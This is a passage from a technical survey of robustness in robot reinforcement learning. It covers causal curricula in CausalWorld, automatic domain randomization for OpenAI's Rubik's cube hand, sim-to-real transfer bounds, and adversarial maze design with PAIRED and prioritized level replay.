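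If the scores stay flat, the next test is to give the policy the hidden settings. A policy that succeeds only with them would show that the missing information was the obstacle. Designers could then train a policy to estimate the settings from its recent observations, as in *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025), or train specialists for different settings and switch between them, as in *Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (2025). If a specialist trained on heavy blocks also handled light ones, a single strategy would work for both, and the earlier training would have failed to find it.

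### Changing one property, in stages

Varying one property at a time works better. Wang (2024, *Exploring CausalWorld*) trained SAC agents on the pushing task while varying only the block's size, the goal's pose or the block's weight. The weight ranged from 15 g to 500 g, a far wider range than spaces A and B together. Wang compared training from scratch with two methods that start from an easier problem. Fine-tuning continues training an agent on the varied task after it has learned to push a fixed block to a fixed goal. A staged curriculum starts with fixed values and widens the range within a single training run.

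The best method depended on which property varied. For size, two stages worked best if the switch came neither too early nor too late. For goal pose, fine-tuning gave the highest reward. For weight, which the agent could not observe, switching to the full range before the agent had mastered the fixed block worked best. Fine-tuning the whole agent did worse than training from scratch in this case, probably because its value network had learned to predict rewards for one weight and could not detect the change.

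These results make it less likely that hidden weight alone caused the fully randomized agents to fail. They also make it harder to interpret a test in which the policy is given its hidden settings. Wang found that adding variables such as weight and friction to the agent's observations could lower performance, perhaps because they distracted it from the goal and the block's position. A policy that still fails when given the settings may therefore be failing because it uses them poorly.

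Wang also tested the agents beyond their training ranges, extending the range by about 67% for size, 13% for goal pose and 21% for weight. The staged or fine-tuned agents usually matched or beat those trained from scratch. But Wang did not vary all the properties together, so it remains unclear whether training in stages would have made the third curriculum succeed. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2021) automated part of the design work in *Learning Multi-Objective Curricula for Robotic Policy Learning*, using networks that choose starting states, intermediate goals and extra rewards. They report faster learning and better final performance than with other automatic curricula on a series of manipulation tasks.

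### CausalCF: learning to predict counterfactual physics

*Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (He, Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) introduces CausalCF, a method meant to give the agent some knowledge of physics as well as more variants. CausalCF trains a second network to answer counterfactual questions. The network receives a recording of the robot handling a block and a changed starting situation, then predicts how the block would move. To predict this well, it should have to infer hidden properties such as mass from the recording. CausalCF appends the vector in which the network stores this information to everything the agent observes.

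He and colleagues trained SAC agents on the pushing task for 7 million steps. An agent whose environment never changed scored above 0.9 after about 1.5 million steps. When the goal pose changed every episode, a plain agent reached only about 0.8 by the end of training, while CausalCF matched the agent trained in the unchanging environment. The full version of CausalCF, which keeps updating the vector as the agent improves, did at least as well as the other agents on 10 of the 12 protocols. They then gave the vector from pushing to a new agent that was learning to pick up blocks. This agent scored above 0.9 in training, compared with about 0.8 for an agent without the vector, and did at least as well on 8 of the 12 protocols.

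He and colleagues conclude that the vector captures causal mechanisms that the two tasks share, but their evidence is weak. The vector seems to stay the same between updates, whatever block the robot is handling. If so, it gives the agent no information about the current block's weight. A constant input does little more than shift the network's internal thresholds, which training could adjust anyway. The experiment lacks a control agent that receives an arbitrary vector of the same length. If that agent also improved, the gain would not come from information about physics.

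*Causal Curiosity* (2020), the earlier method that CausalCF builds on, avoids this problem. The agent first learns actions that reveal a block's properties, and the results of those actions become part of its observations, so blocks of different weights can produce different inputs. The agents trained on masses from 0.1 to 0.5 kg and were tested at 0.7 and 0.75 kg.

He and colleagues also found that all their agents did worse when the block's starting pose changed, whereas Ahmed and colleagues had found that agents coped with new starting poses even after training without any changes. He and colleagues think their agents had learned one particular way to first grasp the block. How far an agent happens to explore may therefore affect its robustness as much as the curriculum does, which would make results from different studies hard to compare.

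CausalCF does not address the failure of full randomization, because the agents trained with changes to the goal pose only.

### Later work on the benchmark

Several later studies use CausalWorld for narrower questions. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 11,520 policies on an adapted version in which one finger reaches for or pushes a cube. The policies used camera images compressed by a separately trained network. The researchers trained them on cubes of four colours, then tested them on new colours, a sphere and, for some policies, the real robot. Many performed well, including on the real robot, even though the simulator's physics had not been randomized. Most of these tests changed only the object's appearance, so they don't show that the policies could handle heavier blocks or rougher floors.

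In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), one finger must reach a target without first touching any of several distracting objects. The objects' positions vary, and the agent sees only images.

Resani and Shi (2026) also study changes in physics in *Do-JEPA*, but they test predictions instead of a policy. They train a world model on pairs of runs that start from the same saved simulator state, with the finger carrying out an action in one run and a mirrored version of it in the other. The model learns to predict the difference between the two outcomes. The WhatIf model pairs its runs in a similar way.

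When Resani and Shi changed the mass and friction, their model's error in predicting an action's effect on the block was about 20% lower than that of a model trained on the same runs without comparing them. But its error in predicting what would happen next was about 50% higher. Adding the comparison as a short final stage of training removed this increase and still lowered the effect error by 13%. A robot might plan better with such a model under new physics, but the CausalWorld experiments don't test this.

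### What a robust agent must have learned

The hope behind CausalWorld was that agents trained on interventions would learn the causal structure that the variants share. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a related claim, that an agent that does well under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

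In the theorem, the environment is a causal Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and a utility function scores the result. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best achievable. The interventions are "local", meaning they change a variable's value by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or adding 2. They include mixtures, in which each of several interventions happens with a given probability. The agent knows which intervention has taken place and chooses a policy for it.

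For almost all such problems, the optimal policies for every mixture of local interventions determine the whole causal graph upstream of the utility, along with its probabilities. Policies with regret of at most δ determine an approximate model, which may omit some weak causal links. For small δ, the model's errors are proportional to δ.

Decisions can reveal probabilities. For example, a robot must choose between a firm and a gentle push without knowing whether a block is heavy. It earns 1 for pushing a heavy block firmly or a light block gently, and 0 otherwise. We want to infer the probability p that the block is heavy from the robot's choice. If it chooses the firm push, we learn only that p is at least 0.5.

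Now suppose that someone replaces the block with a light one with probability q, and that the robot knows q. The block is then heavy with probability (1 − q)p, and the best choice switches from firm to gentle when this probability falls to 0.5. If an optimal robot switches at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. If the robot may have a regret of up to 0.1, it could switch when the probability of a heavy block is anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, so we know only that p is between 0.72 and 0.88.

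The same procedure can uncover causes. We could set the block's material to steel and look for the switching point again. If the switching point moves, the material affects the weight. The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the general intuition that, to control the utility despite disturbances, an agent must account for the utility's direct causes, then their causes, and so on up the graph.

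Here, "learned" means that the agent's policies together contain the same information as the causal model, so someone with access to them could reconstruct it. The theorem doesn't imply that the network stores the model separately or uses it to plan.

The original proof also leaves out tasks like CausalWorld's, in which a robot changes its environment by pushing blocks. The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change any part of the environment that affects the utility, an assumption that holds when a doctor makes a diagnosis. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to tasks where the decision does change the environment, including those with a sequence of decisions and incomplete observations.

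### Why training on interventions may not be enough

The theorem assumes an agent that already has low regret and doesn't cover how to train one. Richens and Everitt note that agents that must do well in many environments have an incentive to learn a causal model, but that a simple reward signal may not be enough to teach it. If the training data fit several causal models equally well, for instance, no algorithm can identify the right one.

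The fully randomized agents in CausalWorld trained with interventions on every task variable, but the training algorithms failed to produce a skilled policy from this varied experience. The agents never achieved low regret, so the theorem does not apply to them.

Success in space A would not have been enough either. The theorem requires low regret under all local interventions on all the variables, including extreme ones, whereas space A covers a limited range of each. If one way of pushing works for every block between 15 and 45 g, a policy could have low regret throughout that range without containing any information about mass. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of changes still requires some causal knowledge, but less of it. The agents trained with varied goals might only need to know how a push moves a block of the default weight on the default floor.

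## A robot hand trained on widening physics ranges, and what theory guarantees

The CausalWorld agents that trained with every property varying at once learned almost nothing. A year earlier, OpenAI had trained a policy for a five-fingered robot hand with wider variation in gravity and object mass, and that policy sometimes solved a Rubik's cube on a real hand. Training began with a single simulator setting, and the ranges widened only as the policy learned to handle them.

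Varying the physics to help a policy transfer to a real robot was already an established method. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2018), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a target while varying properties such as mass, friction and the time between actions. The policy then worked on a real arm without further training. OpenAI used the method that year to train a robot hand to turn a block, but its researchers spent months tuning the ranges manually.

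### Widening the ranges automatically

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced this tuning with an algorithm, automatic domain randomization. Each physical setting has its own range, which starts as a single value taken from measurements of the real robot. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a setting at random and fix it at one end of its current range. Draw all the other settings from their own ranges.
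2. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches.
3. After enough runs at that end, average the results. If the average reaches an upper threshold, move that end outward by a fixed step. If it is at or below a lower threshold, move the end inward. Otherwise leave it where it is.

Between these tests, the policy trains on simulators with every setting drawn from its current range.

Suppose friction currently ranges from 0.8 to 1.2, the step is 0.05, the thresholds are 10 and 20 goals, and the algorithm averages over ten runs. It fixes friction at 1.2, and the policy averages 23 goals, so the algorithm raises the upper end to 1.25. At 1.25 the policy averages 14, so the upper end stays there while training continues. If the average had been 8, the algorithm would have moved the upper end back to 1.2. It tests and adjusts the lower end separately, so a policy that can hold a sticky cube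 but drops a slippery one might train on friction from 0.8 to 1.6.

To measure how broad the ranges have become, Akkaya and colleagues use the average logarithm of their widths:

H = (1/d) · Σ log(high_i − low_i)

Here d is the number of settings. Increasing the width of the friction range from 0.40 to 0.45 units adds about 0.12 to its term in the sum. If H rises by 0.69, the ranges have doubled in width on average.

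In simulation, Akkaya and colleagues found that a policy trained on gradually widening ranges also learned faster than policies trained from scratch on fixed ranges of four different widths. The wider the fixed range, the longer learning took. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that if the task were hard enough and the ranges wide enough, an untrained policy would get too little reward to learn anything, which fits what happened in CausalWorld.

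### Ten trials on a real hand

The researchers tested a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial robot hand with 20 motor-driven joints, on two tasks. In the first, the hand had to turn a block to a series of requested orientations. In the second, it had to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the policy only had to carry them out by flipping the cube and rotating its top face. Each trial ended when the hand reached 50 goals, dropped the object or ran out of time.

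The table gives the average number of goals reached. Each real-hand figure comes from ten trials and includes its standard error.

| Training | Block, simulation | Block, real hand | Cube, real hand | Cube solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, two weeks | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 | 3.8 ± 1.0 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, longer run | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 1 of 10 |
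| Automatic ranges, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 | 26.8 ± 4.9 | 2 of 10 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because those policies had the same training time, computing power and network design. On the block, the policy with manual ranges did slightly better than the other in simulation but much worse on the real hand. The simulated test used the manual ranges, so it measured how well each policy handled conditions the designers had thought of and was a poor guide to which would work on the robot.

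The later rows don't isolate the effect of wider ranges, because the longer runs also had more training and computing power, and the researchers kept improving the simulator and the network. After two weeks of training, the policy with automatic ranges reached roughly twice as many cube goals as the policy without them, but neither completed even half of the moves in any trial. Solving the cube took both automatic widening and months of training, during which the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

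A full solution required 43 goals. The best policy completed it in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. These trials used a modified cube with built-in sensors that measured each face's angle. When the policy relied on cameras for the angles, it averaged 12.8 goals and never solved the cube. Each row covers a single policy, so the standard errors reflect variation between trials but not between training runs.

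### Signs that the policy adapts during a trial

The policy never receives the friction or the size of the cube as an input. Its recurrent network does have a memory, an internal state that it carries from one step to the next. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that training on so many simulators taught the network to infer the physics from the cube's movements and adjust.

They tested this with 10,000 simulated trials of 50 flips each. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones took about 4. That improvement alone is weak evidence, because the cube began each trial in a random position and probably sat better in the hand after a few flips. They also ran a cleaner test, wiping the policy's memory after the 10th and 30th flips while leaving the cube where it was. The next flip took longer, and then the policy sped up again.

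The memory might have been helping in another way, such as by averaging out noise in the position readings. To check, the researchers trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's internal state whether a physical setting was above or below average. At the start of a trial, the predictions were no better than chance. Within about ten seconds, they were right more than 80% of the time for the cube's size, but only 50–60% of the time for its mass. Akkaya and colleagues think mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly. The policy for the block, which tosses the block around, stored more information about mass.

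When the researchers changed the physics in the middle of a trial, the policy slowed down and failed more often, then recovered, as expected. When they disabled a random joint partway through, failures jumped and then gradually declined, but performance never caught up with trials in which the joint had been disabled from the start. They suggest that the policy's memory may have become fixed early in the trial.

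All these measurements come from simulation. On the real hand, the researchers thought the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial than later, which is consistent with adaptation. The policy also managed several moves with a rubber glove on the hand or with some fingers tied together, but the researchers did not count successes in either case.

### Why memory matters in theory

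Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, give a mathematical account of when this kind of training should work. They treat a simulator as a set of Markov decision processes that differ only in their transition probabilities, with episodes of H steps. One member of the set is the real world, and nobody knows which. The sim-to-real gap of a policy π is

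Gap(π) = V*(real) − V^π(real)

where V* is the best achievable expected return and V^π is the return that π gets. The agent doesn't know which member of the set it is in. Chen and colleagues assume that domain randomization succeeds completely, so that it finds the policy with the highest average return over the set.

That policy generally needs memory. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of 100 steps, and only one button earns a point when pressed. It is the left button in half the simulators and the right button in the other half. A policy without memory loses at least 50 points in one of the two cases, and this loss grows in proportion to the length of the episode. A policy with memory can press left once, see whether it earned a point, and use the correct button from then on, so it loses at most 1 point however long the episode is.

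Chen and colleagues prove three upper bounds on the gap, each up to a constant factor.

| Simulated family | Extra assumption | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| M simulators | Any two differ clearly (by at least δ) in what some action does | D · M³ · log(MH) · log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ |
| M simulators | None | D · √(M³ · H · log(MH)) |
| Infinitely many | Returns change smoothly near the real world | D · √(d_e · H · log(HN)) / ν + L · ε |

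S is the number of states, and D is an upper bound on the time it takes to get from any state to any other. In the last row, d_e and N measure how complex the family is. ν is the probability of drawing a simulator within distance ε of the real world, and L is an upper bound on how fast returns change with distance.

The first row corresponds to the two buttons. The agent can try the actions that distinguish the simulators, work out which one it is in, and then act optimally, so the loss barely grows with longer episodes. In the second row, some simulators may be too similar to tell apart, and the loss can grow with the square root of H. If episodes are 100 times longer, the bound on total loss grows about tenfold, so the bound on loss per step falls to about a tenth. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can avoid a loss of order √(DMH) in the worst case, so the second row's dependence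 on H is close to the best possible.

The proof bounds the trained policy's loss by comparing it with another policy, so it doesn't require knowing what the trained policy does. Suppose a mathematician can design a policy that loses at most C points in each of the M simulators. The trained policy has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most C and its total loss is at most M · C. No loss can be negative, so its loss in any one simulator, including the one that matches the real world, is at most M · C. With ten simulators and C = 5, the real robot loses at most 50 points.

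This argument also shows that a larger family weakens the guarantee. The trained policy may give up real-world performance to do well in other simulators, and it can give up more when the real world is a smaller part of the set. In the infinite case, ν plays the same role. If a designer doubles the width of ten independent ranges, the chance of drawing a simulator close to the real one falls by a factor of about 1,000, and the main term of the bound grows by the same factor.

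On OpenAI's hand, performance improved as the ranges widened. That doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the family of simulators already includes the real world. Widening a range that already covers the real world makes conditions like the real world's a smaller share of training, but widening a range that doesn't cover it can bring it in. Policies trained on the manual ranges transferred poorly, which suggests that the real hand was outside those ranges.

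The other assumptions are demanding too. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out permanent mistakes such as dropping the cube. Chen and colleagues show that without this condition, the gap can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. The bounds are also loose. With ten simulators, D = 10, rewards of at most 1 per step, and a constant factor of 1, the second bound exceeds the largest possible loss unless an episode lasts at least about 1.7 million steps, or about 38 hours at the 12.5 steps per second of OpenAI's hand. The theorems explain how losses scale and why memory helps, but they can't predict how a particular robot will perform.

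### Estimating the physics on a real arm

*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests the theory's main recommendation on a real robot arm, which had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. In simulation, the researchers varied the box's mass and its friction with the table and the tool. The baseline policy received only the current situation as input. The other policies also received an estimate of the physics, or "context", which a second network produced from recent movements.

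They compared three ways of training this second network. The first trained it to output the true simulator settings, the second to produce whatever information helped predict the next state, and the third only through the policy's own objective. The third is closest to how the memory of OpenAI's hand was trained.

Iannotta and colleagues tested each policy on the real arm with three surfaces and four boxes, for 60 episodes per test, and repeated the training three times. The baseline succeeded in 69% of episodes, and the policy with the next-state method succeeded in 78%. When the box's centre of mass also varied, the success rates fell to 32% and 48%.

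An estimate of the physics can help on a real robot, but whether it does depends on the type of estimate. When the centre of mass varied, the policy that received estimates of the true settings earned slightly less reward than the baseline. Training through the policy's own objective gave uneven results, because one of three runs failed to learn the task even in simulation.

The context reduced failures but closed little of the gap between simulation and reality. In the easier version of the task, the baseline's success rate dropped from 93% in simulation to 69% on the robot, and the next-state policy's dropped from 99% to 78%. An accurate estimate of mass and friction can't correct for other differences between the simulator and the robot.

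### Fitting the ranges to real data

If the real system has to be in the family and shouldn't be a tiny part of it, an obvious step is to choose the ranges from measurements. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that does this with a log of real transitions. Each entry records a state s, an action a and the next state s'. The method fits a normal distribution over the simulator's settings ξ, with mean μ and covariance Σ, by maximizing

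Σ_i log E_ξ[ P_ξ(s'_i | s_i, a_i) ]

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a simulator drawn from the distribution would produce a given recorded transition. Training then uses simulators drawn from the fitted distribution.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the log grows, the fitted mean converges to the true settings and the spread shrinks to zero. The result requires five main conditions:

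- The real system is a member of the simulated family.
- The transition probabilities are bounded and change continuously with the settings.
- The search covers a bounded region of possible settings.
- Every recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every distribution in the search.
- Only the true settings, with no spread, reproduce the real behaviour in the states and actions that the log covers.

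With a further smoothness condition, the convergence is almost sure, which means that with probability 1 the estimate eventually stays within any chosen distance of the truth. Some of the conditions can be relaxed. For example, the basic result doesn't require the transitions to be independent.

The last condition in the list can fail even in a simple environment. Suppose the chance of slipping in the slippery grid is the unknown setting. A log in which 10% of moves slip fits a simulator with a slip rate of exactly 10%, but it fits a spread of slip rates centred on 10% equally well, because the formula scores each move separately and only the average matters. The method would find the right average but couldn't determine how much to randomize. The condition can also fail when the log leaves out relevant events. If the arm never touches the block, for example, the log contains no information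 about the block's friction. Fickinger and colleagues prove that in such cases the estimate converges to the set of distributions that fit the log equally well.

Their theorems are about finding the right settings and do not prove that the resulting policy has a smaller sim-to-real gap than one trained on uniform ranges. They tighten Chen and colleagues' first bound to grow with log H instead of log³ H, but that bound is for uniform randomization.

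Letting the spread shrink to zero is ideal if the simulator can reproduce the real system exactly. If it can't, more data will narrow training toward one imperfect simulator, and the policy will lose the variety that might have covered the error.

Fickinger and colleagues give a bound for this case:

Gap in the real world ≤ gap in the fitted simulator + 2 · H² · Δ

Δ is the largest difference between the real and fitted distributions of the next state, over all states and actions. The theorem has a factor of 4, but its proof gives 2. For an episode of 100 steps with rewards of at most 1, an error of Δ = 0.001 can add at most 20 points to the gap. An error of 0.01 makes the bound useless, because it allows a loss of 200 points when the total reward is at most 100. The bound also treats the fitted simulator as if it drew new settings at every step, but domain randomization keeps them fixed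 for an episode. The two methods match only when the spread of the settings is zero.

### Tests inside and outside the ranges

Two experiments from 2026 show how results differ when the training physics covers the test conditions and when it doesn't. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) used the Gazebo robot simulator to train a quadrotor to balance an inverted pendulum. They trained one policy with fixed physics and another with mass, inertia and motor response times that changed every ten episodes, by up to 10% either way. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied physics, the policy trained on changing physics averaged a reward of 643, compared with 440 for the other.

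Haridevan and colleagues give no separate range for the test conditions, so these probably fell within the training range. They also report no repeated training runs for the comparison. In a different task on the same platform, final returns varied by about 7% between random seeds, so chance probably doesn't explain the 46% difference. The experiment shows that even modest variation can help a policy handle conditions it was trained on, but it took place entirely in simulation and doesn't test transfer to a real pendulum.

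Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation*, tested a 12-ton excavator that digs steel obstacles out of the ground. Their policy takes a depth map and the obstacle's outline as input, then chooses where to dig, how deep to dig and how far to drag the bucket. During training, soil friction varied from 0.4 to 1, the mass of each soil particle from 10 to 30 kg, and obstacle friction from 0.1 to 1. The obstacle's shape, the soil covering it and the camera's readings also varied.

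Kadokawa and colleagues trained three policies with full randomization and three with variation only in properties irrelevant to the task. The fully randomized policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, both on the real excavator and in a second simulator with more accurate soil. The others succeeded less than 20% of the time. The result shows that the amount of variation matters less than whether it affects the right properties. But the difference can't be attributed to varying physics alone, because full randomization also varied geometry.

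Before relying on the simulator, the researchers also ran a simple check of the assumption the theorems depend on. They gave the real and simulated excavators the same digging commands and compared the buckets' paths. As they varied the mass of the simulated soil, the simulated paths spread enough to span the real ones. This comparison was qualitative and covered only a few movements, but it can reveal when a family of simulators clearly doesn't cover the real machine's behavior.

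However, wide ranges were not enough for the excavator to learn. Policies trained directly on buried obstacles succeeded about 30% of the time or less in simulation, including one whose ranges widened during training. The successful policy practised first on an obstacle lying on a bare surface, then on one lying on soil, and only then on buried ones. This suggests that a designer may need to start with an easier task as well as easier physics. It doesn't show that OpenAI's method would have failed, because the failed policy's ranges widened according to how much data it had collected, whereas OpenAI's algorithm widens them only when the policy succeeds.

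### Robustness and precision

The most common objection to wide ranges is that they make a policy cautious and imprecise. Suppose a robot has to slide a block 30 cm with a single shove, and the distance is inversely proportional to friction. If friction could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a shove that is right for 0.5 sends the block 37.5 cm on the smoothest table and 25 cm on the roughest. If the designer has measured friction and knows it is between 0.48 and 0.52, the error is at most about 1.3 cm, which a single shove can't achieve across the wider range however long the policy trains.

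The usual reply is to measure the system first and randomize only what remains uncertain. Akkaya and colleagues sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands, compared the joint positions, and adjusted the simulated tendons until the two hands moved alike. They report that this calibration improved performance significantly. They calibrated the Rubik's cube only roughly and relied on randomization for the rest.

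Measurements can go out of date, though. When Akkaya and colleagues reran OpenAI's 2018 block policy, it averaged 4.0 goals, down from 18.8 in the original experiment. They attribute the drop to later changes to the robot and simulator. A policy tuned closely to one machine may stop working after maintenance.

Memory can also reduce this loss in performance. In a simulated pendulum task, Iannotta and colleagues varied gravity, length and mass from a tenth to twice their normal values. A policy that received the true values averaged a reward of −384, and one that did not averaged −575. The best policy that inferred the values from its own experience averaged −382. In that task, nearly all the loss came from not knowing the settings, rather than from training on a wide range. Memory does not help with the single shove, because the robot has no earlier attempt to learn from.

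Randomization reduced measured performance only modestly in some of the other experiments. In Haridevan and colleagues' pendulum task, the randomized policy earned about 7% less reward than the fixed one during training. The excavator took about 230 seconds to remove an obstacle, compared with 100 for a human expert. Kadokawa and colleagues trace most of this delay to their digging motion, which moves through many intermediate points to avoid dropping the obstacle, so excessive caution from the training ranges was not the main cause.

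### Effects that no range can express

Randomizing parameters within a range varies only what the simulator already models. If the real hand's gears have some play and the simulated gears don't, no value of friction or mass will reproduce that play. The real hand is therefore outside the family of simulators however wide the ranges are, and Δ in Fickinger and colleagues' bound stays above zero no matter how much data the designer collects.

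One response is to add the missing effect to the simulator and randomize that too. Akkaya and colleagues added models of delayed actions and of play in the motors, and randomized each over its own range. This works for effects that someone has noticed. For the rest, Akkaya and colleagues disturbed the simulation with randomly weighted neural networks, so that the policy had to cope with forces that didn't come from any physical setting.

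Such disturbances enlarge the family of simulators without requiring the designer to understand what is missing. They can help if a policy that corrects for arbitrary disturbances also corrects for the real ones. The theorems don't guarantee this, because the real system may still be far from every simulator in the enlarged family. The hand's success is encouraging, but the comparison between manual and automatic ranges doesn't show how much the random disturbances helped. To measure that, researchers would have to train two policies with the same ranges, only one of them with the disturbances, and compare them on the real hand over many more than ten trials.

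## Mazes redesigned to expose an agent's weaknesses

OpenAI's algorithm widened its ranges as the robot hand improved, but it still drew each simulator at random from those ranges. An algorithm can instead choose each variant according to what the current policy does badly. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this approach unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The designer supplies a simulator with some features left open, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm keeps filling in those features as the policy learns. One complete choice, such as a single maze, is called a level.

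Placing walls at random, as Boustati and colleagues did, wastes training on trivial or impossible mazes. Scattered blocks rarely line up into corridors, so the agent can often walk almost straight to the goal. The waste grows with the complexity of the task. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, added a key and a locked door to their mazes, but in most random layouts the agent can ignore both. They also tested Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. Agents trained on random levels solved none of the 20 hand-designed test puzzles.

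### Average return, worst case and regret

An algorithm that looks for a policy's weaknesses needs a way to measure them. Suppose the highest possible return is 1.0 on level A and 0.2 on level B, and a designer must choose between two policies.

| | Level A | Level B | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 1.0 | 0.2 | | | |
| Policy X | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
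| Policy Y | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Policy X has a higher worst-case return than policy Y, 0.2 compared with 0.1. But no policy can do well in level B, and X earns only half the best achievable return in level A. Regret is the best return achievable on a level minus the policy's return there, so it accounts for how well any policy could do on that level. The minimax regret rule chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is Y.

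Maximising average return also selects Y here, but the two rules can disagree when a difficult level is rare. In the small grid with a centre wall in 5% of variants, always going straight had a higher average return than always taking the detour. But going straight has a regret of 3.3 − (−20) = 23.3 when the wall is present, while the detour's regret is never more than 2.3, so minimax regret selects the detour however rare the wall is.

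The choice of rule matters even more when an adversary builds the levels. An adversary rewarded for low returns can wall off the goal. Regret is zero in such a maze, because no policy could have done better, so an adversary rewarded for regret has to leave a way through. Dennis and colleagues showed this difference using a simulated hopping robot and adversaries that pushed on its joints. Once they removed the limits on the adversaries' strength, the adversary that minimized return drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the one that maximized regret kept the task possible.

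Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, under two conditions. Such a policy must exist, and the gap between the lowest reward for success and the highest reward for failure must be larger than the spread of rewards within either group. A common maze reward breaks the second condition. Mead and colleagues' mazes give a reward between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, depending on speed, and 0 for failing, so the slowest success beats failure by only 0.1. A policy that fails in a long maze where the best possible reward is 0.3 has a regret of 0.3. Another policy solves every maze but gets 0.5 in one where the best possible reward is 0.9, so it has a regret of 0.4, and minimax regret would prefer the policy that fails.

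### An adversary that places the walls

Computing regret requires the best achievable return, which nobody knows for a new maze. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent:

1. An adversary network builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and then one block after another.
2. The policy in training (the protagonist) and a second policy (the antagonist) each attempt the maze several times.
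3. The antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return serves as the estimate of regret.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The adversary and the antagonist try to raise the estimate, and the protagonist tries to lower it.

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail it. Agents get more reward for solving a maze quickly, so the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes. Training is not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If it does, and the adversary and antagonist also couldn't gain by changing their strategies together, the protagonist has a minimax regret policy.

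Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes designed by a person. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a return-minimizing adversary and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In another, called Maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials, while the other two groups never reached the goal. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs.

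Later experiments were less favourable. When Mead and colleagues ran PAIRED again, it did about as well as random generation on ordinary mazes and extremely badly on mazes that required a key. They explain that both agents train on the same mazes. If neither has learned to use a key, a maze that requires one looks impossible, and the adversary is not rewarded for building it. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports a different failure in a car-racing game. The adversary found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, the tracks became simpler over time, and the protagonist eventually drove badly even on easy ones.

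### Keeping hard mazes and editing them

Jiang and colleagues showed that an algorithm can find hard mazes without learning to build them. Their method, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of mazes with high estimated regret. Sometimes it generates a random maze, runs the agent in it once, and adds the maze to the store if its estimated regret is high enough. The rest of the time, the agent replays a stored maze, usually one with high regret, and learns from the attempt.

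The agent never learns from its attempts at the new random mazes. The earlier version of the algorithm did train on them, and Jiang and colleagues prove that this weakens the guarantee. If a share p of training comes from replayed levels, the policy's worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by up to 2 · (B⁺ − B⁻) · (1 − p), where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, the bound allows an excess of 1, which is the largest possible, so it is uninformative. Training only on replayed levels makes p equal to 1 and the excess zero.

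After 250 million steps, the robust version solved significantly more of the test mazes than the earlier version or random generation, with the same number of updates. Both replay methods also beat PAIRED trained for 3 billion steps. The robust agent had learned to roughly follow the wall on its right, a strategy that works in many different mazes. In the racing game, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on tracks defined by at most 12 points and tested them on copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which take more than 12 points to define. The robust version again did better than the earlier one, with half as many updates.

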